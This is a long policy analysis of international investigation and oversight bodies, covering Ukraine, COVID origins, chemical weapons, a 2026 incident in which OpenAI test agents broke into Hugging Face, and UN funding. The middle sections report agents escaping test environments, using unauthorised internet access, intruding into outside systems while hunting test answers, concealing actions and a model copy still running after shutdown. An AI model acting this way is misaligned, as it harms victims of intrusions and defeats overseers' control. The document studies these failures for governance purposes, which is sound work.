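In 2022 Russia alleged that laboratories in Ukraine were doing military biological work with support from the US Defense Department. Ukraine and the United States denied it, and UN disarmament officials said they knew of no such programme. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention met in Geneva that September under Article V to discuss the charge. They reached no consensus on whether it had merit, according to Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022).

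Russia then became the first state to take a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report to the convention's review conference a few weeks later. On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft, France, Britain and the United States voted against it, and the ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine yes votes, so the draft would have failed even without a veto. India, which abstained, preferred consultation under the convention, according to its Permanent Mission to the UN's *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (2022). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, said that Western countries had shown "that the law does not apply to them", according to The New Daily's *UN denies Russian bid for bioweapons probe* (2022).

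The Council had good reasons to refuse. Russia had offered little evidence, and it had proposed a commission of governments that included Russia itself and the United States, one of the accused. But even a well-founded complaint would probably have failed, since the United States could have vetoed an investigation. The Secretary-General's Mechanism did not apply because it covers only the alleged use of weapons, and Russia alleged that the laboratories were developing them. The failed protocol of 2001 would have given the convention its own investigators. Without them, it is hard to prove or refute an allegation officially.

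### The search for the origins of COVID-19

A government may fear the findings of an outbreak investigation even if the investigation accuses no one. Foreign experts visited Wuhan more than a year after the first known cases of COVID-19, and WHO and China published a joint study of the virus's origins in March 2021. The study rated a laboratory accident as an "extremely unlikely" origin. WHO then set up a group of 27 independent experts, who worked for more than three years and reported on 27 June 2025.

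WHO's investigation into the origins of SARS-CoV-2 lacked key data. Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that despite repeated requests China had not provided hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, detailed information on animals sold at Wuhan's markets, or information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. WHO had also asked other governments for their intelligence reports on the origins and had not received them, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*.

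The group found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favoured an animal source. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, said that without the Chinese data the experts could not confirm or rule out a laboratory accident, Saudi Gazette reports. One member resigned, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report, according to Global News. China's health commission rejected part of the report and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025).

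In 2023, Chinese scientists shared genetic data from swabs they had taken at a Wuhan market in early 2020. The data showed that animals able to catch the virus, such as raccoon dogs, had been there. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* calls this further but inconclusive evidence of a possible source. If the data had been shared three years earlier, investigators might have been able to trace the animals back to the farms that supplied them.

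### What investigators need

| Case | Access | Who investigated | Could they name a culprit? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, 2013 | 5 days after the attack | A temporary UN team | No | Sarin confirmed |
| Kafr Zeita, 2016 | None to the town | A permanent OPCW team | Yes | Syrian air force named after 9 years |
| COVID-19 | More than a year after the first cases | Outside experts convened by WHO | No | Inconclusive |
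| Laboratories in Ukraine, 2022 | None | Nobody | No | Council refused to investigate |
| Trench in Ukraine, 2024 | Ukraine controlled the site | Ukraine, with OPCW-approved laboratories | Not without a further step | Tear gas confirmed |

Consent to an investigation is most useful when a state gives it before coming under suspicion. Syria could keep investigators out, but it could not stop them from publishing because, by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, it had accepted a body that could decide by majority vote. WHO's members have accepted no comparable duty to hand over laboratory records after an outbreak.

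Quick access matters most when the evidence does not last or exists in only one place. The OPCW did not need to visit Kafr Zeita because victims, neighbouring countries and other governments held much of the evidence. In Wuhan, WHO needed the cooperation of the state that held almost all of it. An international body can therefore establish facts against a government's wishes, but mainly when the evidence is available outside that government's control.

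Permanent staff help because their membership and methods are already settled when a case arises. The 2013 mission worked quickly at Ghouta largely by luck, because it was already in Damascus for another purpose. A mandate to identify the culprit also matters, but it should include a duty to publish the evidence and any expert dissent, as the dispute over Douma shows.

In an AI incident, investigators' access to evidence would fall between what they had in Syria and in Wuhan. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim had records of the intrusion, which investigators could examine without American permission. The developer's records could be as hard to obtain as those in Wuhan. The General Assembly could create a Secretary-General's mechanism for such incidents by resolution, as it did for chemical and biological weapons in 1987, without a treaty or the Security Council's approval.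 The mechanism could draw on a roster of specialists from national AI institutes. It could probably establish what an agent had done to its victims, but not why the developer had let it happen.

### What would settle the question

Ukraine could now ask the OPCW to help identify who dropped the grenade in September 2024. Investigators should be able to reach a conclusion, even about a permanent member of the Security Council, because Ukraine controls the evidence, laboratories have already confirmed the gas, and Russia has no veto in the OPCW. Getting states outside the two camps to accept that conclusion would be harder. If India, South Africa and others that opposed the 2018 decision backed a finding against Russia, or against Ukraine if the evidence pointed that way, it would greatly weaken the criticism that attribution only reflects which side has more allies. If the votes split as they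 did in 2018, critics would have a strong case that a majority can publish a finding without getting other states to accept it as fact.

For outbreaks, the test of international oversight is whether governments will commit to sharing data before the next one begins. They could agree that a state must release early virus sequences and admit a WHO team within a fixed number of days, and then practise this in a simulated outbreak. A government that refused to take part in the exercise would be unlikely to open its laboratories in a real emergency.

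## Can these bodies reach private developers?

Private companies build most frontier AI, but universal-membership bodies have authority only over states. Sceptics conclude that such a body could reach the people who decide what to train and test only through the developer's home government, usually that of the United States or China. Supporters reply that chemical companies and airlines have followed internationally agreed rules for decades because governments wrote those rules into national law.

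### Sixty-four days in summer 2026

The breach of Hugging Face is a good test of these arguments. From May to July 2026, OpenAI trained and tested several models on cybersecurity tasks, running them as agents with fewer safeguards than its public products. It intended many of the agents to work alone and offline, but the agents exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

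The agents were mainly looking for answers to test questions, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

The dates below come from OpenAI and from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*.

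| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the internet and a message board without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert reveals that agents have compromised an internal system |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after partial repairs |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion into Hugging Face |
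| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were involved |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds a last copy of a model still running |

OpenAI attributes part of the delay to poor communication. The leaders who handled the alert on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen signs of it in May. If OpenAI had been required to report what that team saw, an outside authority would have had six weeks to intervene before the agents reached Hugging Face.

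A US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have since opened inquiries, and California's attorney general has issued a subpoena. American authorities are well placed to handle the main case because both companies are American. They have less reason to pursue the June intrusion into an Australian government website, and Australian investigators would need American help to compel OpenAI to hand over its records.

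### The Panel's first brief

On 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, "AI Agents, Misalignment, and Loss of Human Control Risks". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people intended. According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, it drew on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. That summary lists no private records or interviews, and the Panel's mandate gives it no right to demand any.

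METR's evidence also had limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and a partner, Redwood Research, to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June and the slow shutdown afterwards. METR acknowledged that it had not covered how well the safeguards worked, how far the breach extended or how well OpenAI had investigated it. Much of the Panel's evidence therefore came from the company under scrutiny or from investigators whose scope it had limited.

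In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can produce agents that adopt their own goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. Stopping these agents therefore did not show that people could control more capable ones. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control or estimate its likelihood.

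The Panel described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adapt, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. It made no recommendations because its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. Its best argument for a role for bodies open to all states was that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern.

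Guterres strongly supported the brief and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage further, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Legit.ng's *As AI Agents Evolve, UN Panel Calls for Stronger Safety Measures* reports that the findings should feed into the next Dialogue in May 2027. Neither OpenAI nor the US government has any duty to answer the Panel.

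### Blaming the model or the company

Some researchers objected that the Panel had focused on the agents and was too lenient with OpenAI. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They think ordinary corporate liability is reason enough to act. The Panel had written that liability is an established tool but raises hard questions about causation, reasonable care and losses too large for one firm to cover. Nguyen and colleagues warn that talk of "rogue" agents could give OpenAI a legal defence, because it makes managers' decisions look like an unforeseeable accident.

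The criticism is partly unfair. The Panel had attributed the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" about training, evaluation and deployment, and had listed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response, according to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. But the disagreement affects which institutions governments need. If the cause was ordinary negligence, American regulators and courts can deal with it, and a lawsuit could force OpenAI to produce internal records that no UN body can demand. If the cause lies in training methods that leading developers share, punishing one company would leave the problem at the others.

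Other developers have had similar incidents. *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (The Decoder) reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Anthropic reported four cases that summer in which its Claude models reached external systems during tests, according to *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). These cases do not prove that training methods are to blame, because several companies could have been careless at the same time.

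### How chemical companies come under a treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts no duties directly on companies. It requires each member state to ban work the treaty prohibits by anyone on its territory, back the ban with criminal penalties and apply it to its citizens abroad. Each state must also have a national authority to deal with the OPCW, the body that oversees the treaty. A factory that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical reports to its own government, which sends a national declaration to the OPCW.

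In the United States, a 1998 law lets the government seek a warrant if a company refuses to admit OPCW inspectors, so a judge can help international inspectors enter a private factory. But the same law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars inspectors from taking samples out of the country. Some other governments have been slow to pass the necessary laws. In the early 2020s the OPCW still counted dozens of members whose legislation did not cover all the main prohibitions.

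American chemical companies supported ratification in 1997, partly because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with states outside it. Their trade association estimated that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out. The industry had also helped work out the inspection rules, partly by hosting trial inspections at its plants.

An AI treaty could use the same arrangement. Developers would report large training runs and serious incidents to a national authority, which in Britain could be the AI Security Institute, and the authority would report to an international body. American companies would still answer to American officials under American law, which partly meets Kratsios's objection to global control. However, a national authority will be only as strict as its government wants.

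### Licences for airlines

The state where an airline is based, not ICAO, issues its operating certificate after checking its crews, maintenance and management, and can suspend it. Other governments usually rely on that certificate instead of repeating all the checks. Under Article 87 of the Chicago Convention, if ICAO's Council decides that an airline is defying a final decision, every member must close its airspace to that airline. Of the powers described so far, this one brings a universal-membership body closest to punishing a company, but it still relies on states to carry out the penalty.

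Home regulators can become too close to the companies they license. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees carry out much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft one day after the second crash, the European Union after two days, and the United States after three. Other governments could protect their own passengers because they control their own airspace, but they have much less control over an AI agent that arrives through the internet.

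Aviation regulators also require manufacturers to get permission before flying a prototype. An AI licence would need to cover testing too, since OpenAI was still testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues developed this idea for AI in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They proposed an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions (states or other territories with their own laws) rather than companies. It would check whether a jurisdiction's rules and enforcement met agreed minimum standards. Participating states would ban imports of goods that relied on AI from uncertified jurisdictions and stop exporting advanced chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions.

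ICAO's audits already work partly this way, but each government decides for itself how to respond to a bad result, as Japan did with Thai airlines. Under the proposal by Trager and colleagues, governments would commit to trade restrictions in advance, so a state that failed could not bargain with each of them separately.

The restrictions would work if developers had more to lose from exclusion than from meeting the standards, and if certified states could credibly threaten to exclude them. Suppose a developer earns $30 billion a year, a third of it in certified states, and meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion. If its state were not certified, it would lose $10 billion, so it would have good reason to press its government to qualify. But if the certified states would lose $25 billion by giving up its models, the developer might doubt that they would enforce the restrictions and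 wait for them to back down.

Without trade restrictions, developers could move to whichever country had the weakest rules. Shipowners already do something similar. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, though few of the owners are based there. Governments responded by inspecting foreign ships in their own ports and detaining unsafe ones. They could likewise test foreign AI models before allowing companies to sell them, but this would do little to control open-weight models.

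Governments could start with something less ambitious. According to the United Nations, Costa Rica has proposed that they agree on comparable risk classifications and compatible incident reports before the 2027 Dialogue, while working towards "mutual recognition of testing, auditing, and certification". Governments would then have a common basis for judging one another's rules before deciding whether to restrict trade.

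### Letters from UN experts

UN human rights experts can write to a company without going through its government. The Human Rights Council appoints these independent, unpaid experts, many of whom are called special rapporteurs. They describe the alleged abuse, ask questions and usually give the company 60 days to reply, after which the UN publishes the letter and any reply. They rely on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, companies should avoid harming human rights and help to put right any harm they cause, but the principles are not binding, and the experts cannot compel a reply.

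In October 2019 David Kaye, then special rapporteur on freedom of expression, wrote to NSO Group, the Israeli company that sells Pegasus spyware to governments. He asked how its new human rights policy would work in practice. NSO defended the policy in its reply but kept its customers' identities confidential, so outsiders could not check whether the policy had stopped any sales.

The same month, WhatsApp sued NSO in California over attacks on about 1,400 users. In 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, which the judge later cut to about $4 million. She also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. The lawsuit took six years and achieved much more than the letter, but few victims could afford such a case.

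Letters can still put a company's answer, or its silence, on the public record. The experts do not need the home government's permission to send them, so they can write to American companies even though the United States has left the Human Rights Council. They could, for example, ask OpenAI what its agent did with the Australian government's files.

### What the developers asked for

At the Security Council's September meeting, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for more than letters. OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do and assessing the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for fast, accurate systems for reporting and classifying incidents, and for secure channels for governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure to share information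 about emerging threats.

Amodei asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify commitments, common tests for misuse and loss of control, and notification of incidents serious enough to affect global security. The notification resembles the incident channel that the United States and China announced two days later. In Xinhua's account, neither Altman nor Amodei asked for a body that could license developers or stop their work.

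Amodei also proposed starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already bars its parties from developing such weapons by any means, and Security Council resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires all states to outlaw their development by private groups. A new ban would add little unless it also required developers to test whether their models can help develop these weapons and to block that use.

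Critics worry that companies helping to write the rules will write them to suit themselves. Large developers can afford big testing departments, so expensive standards could protect them from smaller competitors. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Bengio told the Council that governments should not accept companies' claim that they are trapped in a race, because the race results from the companies' own choices. Delangue asked for mandatory sharing of agent traces, the complete records of what agents did. He also promoted open-source AI, which benefits his own business.

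Companies may have more influence through the information they control than through their speeches. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem and later attributed it to misaligned models, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour and announced its own system for disclosing such cases. Bengio asked the Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting mechanism. Without them, each company decides what counts as an incident.

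Other public records do not fill the gap. The OECD monitors AI incidents, but its entry *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026) is AI-generated and based on a news article. A monitor that depends on the press will miss incidents that companies keep to themselves.

Company involvement does not necessarily harm oversight. Chemical companies helped shape the OPCW's inspection rules, and inspectors still enter their plants. But governments adopted those rules, and the inspectors work for the OPCW. OpenAI, by contrast, decided which week of its incident METR could examine.

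### Checking the companies' lists

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with access to training data and the right to run the models involved. Governments could use similar access to estimate how many incidents companies fail to report.

Suppose a developer reports ten incidents from a year of tests. Outside investigators search the same logs without seeing that list and find eight incidents, six of which the developer had reported. Since the investigators found six of the developer's ten, they probably find about 60% of all incidents. If so, there were about 13 incidents in total, and the developer missed or withheld about three. The true number could be higher, because agents that hide their actions well may escape both searches.

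If trials with several developers showed that their lists were nearly complete, voluntary reports with outside spot checks might be enough, and a universal body would only need to collect and compare the reports. If the lists had large gaps, governments would need to make reporting a legal duty, and developers' home governments would have to enforce it.

The Australian intrusion could show whether the United States would do that for a foreign victim. If American authorities obtain OpenAI's records and share them with Australia, national law can protect people abroad without a new international body. Australia will have a strong argument for an international duty to disclose if it receives only what OpenAI chooses to send.

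## Money, staff and expertise

Outside investigators can check a developer's list of incidents only if someone pays them and they know what to look for. Many bodies open to all states are short of both money and specialists. Their defenders think this is a temporary problem, caused largely by one big debtor, and that governments could end it by paying what they owe. Sceptics think it will last, because they doubt that a body can monitor the governments it depends on for money, or judge the work of engineers it cannot afford to hire.

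### How an approved budget runs out of cash

The UN's regular budget pays for its permanent staff, its meetings and much of its human rights and disarmament work. Peacekeeping has a separate budget. The Secretary-General proposes a figure each year, and a group of budget experts, the Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), comments on it. The General Assembly's Fifth Committee, which includes all 193 members, then negotiates the budget. For 2026 the Assembly approved $3.45 billion, about 7% less than the year before.

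The UN bills each member for a share that depends mainly on national income. The United States' share is 22%, China's is 20% and Japan's is 6.9%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026) reports an American bill of $767 million. If the United States paid nothing and everyone else paid on time, the money would last until about 12 October.

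Paying late can do almost as much damage as not paying, because money that arrives at the end of the year comes too late for work that officials have already cancelled. An approved budget lets officials spend, but they need cash to pay salaries. In 2024 the UN collected 102.9% of that year's dues, because some members also paid old debts, but $490 million of this arrived only in December. The United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025) reports that officials had restricted spending since January to avoid a default. They still had to borrow $250 million from a reserve fund in September, $227 million from a special account in October and $130 million from closed tribunals in November. The total was a record, according to Pew Research Center (2025), which counts five occasions since July 2019 when the UN drew on its reserves.

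Until recently the UN's rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to return unspent money to members as credits against later bills. Guterres called the effect a race to bankruptcy. Suppose the budget is $100 and a member that owes $22 never pays. The UN spends the $78 it collects and records the missing $22 as unspent. It then credits $22 to all members, including the debtor, so it bills them only $78 the next time and collects 78% of that, or $61. In the third round it collects $47. Real credits take longer to fall due, but the effect is the same.

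On 30 June 2026 the Assembly changed the rule for a four-year trial, so that the UN returns unspent money only if it has the cash. Without the change, the UN would have given up $420 million in January 2027, about an eighth of a year's budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). The UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said the change "does not do away with all the problems" and that the real fix is for members to pay in full.

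### Who owes the money

In October 2026, India told the UN's Fifth Committee that unpaid contributions to the regular budget stood at $1.46 billion that autumn, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier, and that one state owed more than 90% of them, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). That state is the United States, which on 30 September owed $1.31 billion to the regular budget and $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, a total of $4.26 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. Washington has said that it owes much less than the UN claims. In September it paid $725 million towards the regular budget, slightly less than one year's bill.

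Some causes of the debt predate the Trump administration. The American financial year starts in October, so payments due early in the calendar year tend to arrive late. In 1994 Congress capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, but the UN now bills the country for 26.15%. The administration has also withheld about $153 million on policy grounds, including $10.6 million meant for the Human Rights Council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt*. The Group of 77 complained in May that one member owed a disproportionate share "despite having the capacity to pay", according to the United Nations (2026).

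An earlier crisis gives some support to both sides. By the late 1990s the United States owed the UN more than $1 billion. A 1999 law released most of the money in return for reforms, and in December 2000 the Assembly cut the American share of the regular budget from 25% to 22%. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, gave $34 million to cover the gap in the first year. The crisis passed, as optimists expect this one to. But the United States, the largest debtor, ended up with a smaller bill, which gave it little reason to pay promptly next time.

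Eugene Chen, a former UN official, told Reuters that the United States will probably lose its Assembly vote in January 2027 if it pays nothing more. It would keep its Security Council veto. If the loss lasted into the session that opens in September 2027, the United States could not vote on whether to continue the AI Panel, which it opposed.

### What oversight loses

The UN abolished some 2,900 posts on 1 January 2026. By October Guterres put the reduction at 3,116, according to allAfrica's *'Need for UN Has Never Been Greater,' UN Chief Says* (2026), and he has proposed cutting another $40.8 million from the budget for 2027. American critics say the UN duplicates work and has too many layers. Navarro (2026), in *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs*, accepts that a leaner organisation is a reasonable goal but argues that nobody can judge the efficiency of an organisation whose spending depends on whether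 it receives its funding.

Oversight suffers when money is short because much of it consists of meetings and investigations, which officials can postpone more easily than they can stop paying permanent staff. The Human Rights Committee, already far behind in handling complaints, normally meets three times a year but met only twice in 2025. In February 2025 the Human Rights Council voted to create a commission of inquiry into abuses in eastern Congo, and months later the UN still lacked the money to start it.

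Governments meanwhile keep giving the UN more work. Five Human Rights Council resolutions required another $14.6 million and 25 new posts for 2026, according to ACABQ (2025), the same year the UN was abolishing thousands of other posts. This mismatch gives governments a quiet way to weaken oversight, because one that could never win a vote to close an investigation may get the same result if enough contributions go unpaid.

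The shortage affects some bodies more than others. The UN's specialised agencies, such as ICAO and the ITU, have their own constitutions and assessed budgets, as do the IAEA and the OPCW. According to CSIS's *What Is the U.S. Posture Toward the United Nations?*, the Trump administration planned to keep funding all four in the 2026 financial year while ending voluntary contributions to many others, including the UN's human rights office. An AI agency with its own treaty and budget would therefore be less exposed to the shortage than one inside the UN Secretariat. But it would still need members to pay, and the United States might not fund an agency that inspected American developers.

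### Four bodies and a national institute

The table gives approximate figures for the mid-2020s. The amount listed for the Panel is the Secretary-General's request for all the new work under the Global Digital Compact, so the Panel's own share must be smaller.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Main task |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Over €400 million, of which about €150 million is for safeguards | About 2,500 | Inspecting nuclear material and helping states use it |
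| OPCW | About €80 million | About 500 | Inspecting chemical sites and investigating attacks |
| Biological Weapons Convention's support unit | About $2 million, including the convention's meetings | 4 | Organising meetings and collecting reports |
| AI Panel's secretariat | Part of $4.4 million requested for 2026 | Seconded from three UN bodies | Supporting 40 experts |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | About £66 million | More than 100 technical staff | Testing frontier models |

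Britain's institute has a budget close to that of the whole OPCW and about twenty times the amount requested for the Compact. Some of the difference reflects the bodies' tasks. Reviewing existing research, as the Panel does, is cheap. The IPCC has produced climate assessments for decades with a small secretariat, less than 10 million Swiss francs a year and the unpaid work of hundreds of scientists. Limited resources are therefore a weak objection to universal bodies that assess evidence, but a much stronger objection to asking such a body to carry out inspections or model tests without a new source of money.

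### Who pays for the Panel

The Panel depends on existing UN resources and gifts, so it has no dedicated contribution from members. The United Nations' *FAQ* says that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat and that the ITU and UNESCO lend staff, but it gives no budget or number of staff.

The office had few resources to share. In late 2024 the Secretary-General asked for $3.6 million for the Compact's new work in 2025 and $4.4 million in 2026, according to ACABQ, the UN's budget advisory committee. ACABQ advised against ten new posts for the office, two of them for policy research, and the Fifth Committee followed that advice, according to CADE's *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*. ACABQ first wanted to know how the office would avoid duplicating other UN work. That was a fair question, but eight months later the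 Assembly gave the office the task of supporting the Panel.

The office relies heavily on voluntary funding, which Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, consider a risk to the Panel's independence. They want clear rules on whose money the UN may accept, so that technology companies cannot use donations to gain political influence. The resolution invites contributions from companies and foundations as well as states, and requires the UN to publish them. It would not stop OpenAI from helping to pay for the next brief about the company, but readers could see the contribution and judge the brief accordingly.

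### Hiring people who understand the models

The UN bases its professional salaries on those of the best-paid national civil service, in practice the US federal government's. A mid-career specialist in New York takes home roughly $150,000 a year. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers several times as much, and Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff at OpenAI signing bonuses of $100 million.

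Britain's institute shows that a public body can recruit good people while paying far less than companies do. It has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 and hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to lead research. But it could offer staff early access to unreleased models, a large supply of computing power and fairly quick decisions. The UN can offer none of these at present, so raising salaries alone would do little to help it recruit.

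Staff turnover would also matter less than it does in nuclear inspection. The OPCW lets most of its staff stay for only seven years, so it loses experience with chemical plants that change slowly. Knowledge of frontier models goes out of date much faster, so an AI agency might do better with terms of two or three years. Many of its staff would then come from the companies they inspected and expect to return to them. The agency would need to bar them from working on a former employer's models and make them wait before taking a job with a company they had inspected.

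Computing power could cost more than people. If a developer trained a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days, and inspectors repeated 1% of the work to check the declared records, they would need about 2.2 million chip-hours. At $3 an hour, one check would cost about $6.5 million, more than the Secretary-General requested for all the Compact's new work in 2026. The agency could run the check on the developer's own chips for less, but it would have to trust machines that the developer controls.

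### Other ways to pay

User fees could cover such costs. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets about 95% of its income from fees, mostly for international patent and trademark applications. The ITU charges for processing satellite filings. States that destroyed chemical weapons had to pay for the OPCW's inspections of the work. A developer with $30 billion in yearly revenue could fund a body the size of Britain's institute with about 0.3% of that revenue.

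Patent applicants pay fees because they want patents, whereas developers would pay for inspections only if their governments made them. A body funded by fees from five companies would also depend on those companies, much as the UN depends on the United States. Governments could reduce that risk by fixing the fee in a treaty and collecting it themselves, so that no company could withhold money after a critical report. But a government that wanted to protect its companies could still withhold the fees.

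The Assembly could instead cap every member's share of the regular budget at 10%. Losing any one contributor would then cost the UN at most $345 million under the 2026 budget, down from $760 million. But other members would have to cover the 12 percentage points cut from the United States' share and the 10 cut from China's, which also comes to about $760 million. Few would volunteer to pay more, and a lower share would again reward the largest debtor.

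Navarro proposes cheaper changes. The UN could publish every quarter what each member has paid, and the next Secretary-General, who takes office on 1 January 2027, could present a plan for solvency before any plan for reform. Publishing payments would embarrass governments that pay late through carelessness, but it would do little about a government that deliberately and openly withholds money.

Voluntary funds can start quickly, but rich governments might pay to test for biological weapons risks and leave out harms that matter more to poorer countries, such as fraud in languages that developers rarely test. A pooled fund would help if donors could not tie their money to particular projects and no donor could provide more than, say, a tenth of the total.

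Governments could also lend experts, as they do to the IAEA. The UN commission that searched for Iraq's weapons in the 1990s relied heavily on staff lent by governments. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. The reports damaged the commission's reputation and helped Iraq to argue that inspectors were spies. The Security Council replaced it that December with a commission whose staff were UN employees. Borrowed specialists would be a greater risk in AI, because someone who had examined a rival's model could take home ideas worth billions of dollars. Having them write tests, train other countries' staff or review published evidence would be less risky than having them inspect a foreign laboratory.

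### What would settle the question

The UN's accounts will show whether its shortage is temporary. The new credit rule removes one cause unrelated to any member's policy. If the United States pays its dues in full for two years and the Human Rights Council's investigations start on time, the optimists are right about the main cause. If investigations still wait for staff after the money arrives, the problem is how the UN sets priorities and hires. The sceptics' case would be strongest if arrears grew again under a later American president who supported the UN. Shortfalls have recurred under both parties since at least 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform*.

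The effect of money on AI expertise would be easier to test. The 117 states that voted to appoint the Panel's members could fund a small testing team. A budget of $10 million a year would cost them an average of about $85,000 each, and rich members could cover the poorest. The team and a national institute could then test the same model separately, which would show whether an international body can hire competent people, get access from developers and find the dangers that the national institute finds. If the team did badly with secure funding, sceptics would have good evidence that money is not the main obstacle. If the 117 governments declined to pay even that much, they would be choosing to keep the money scarce.
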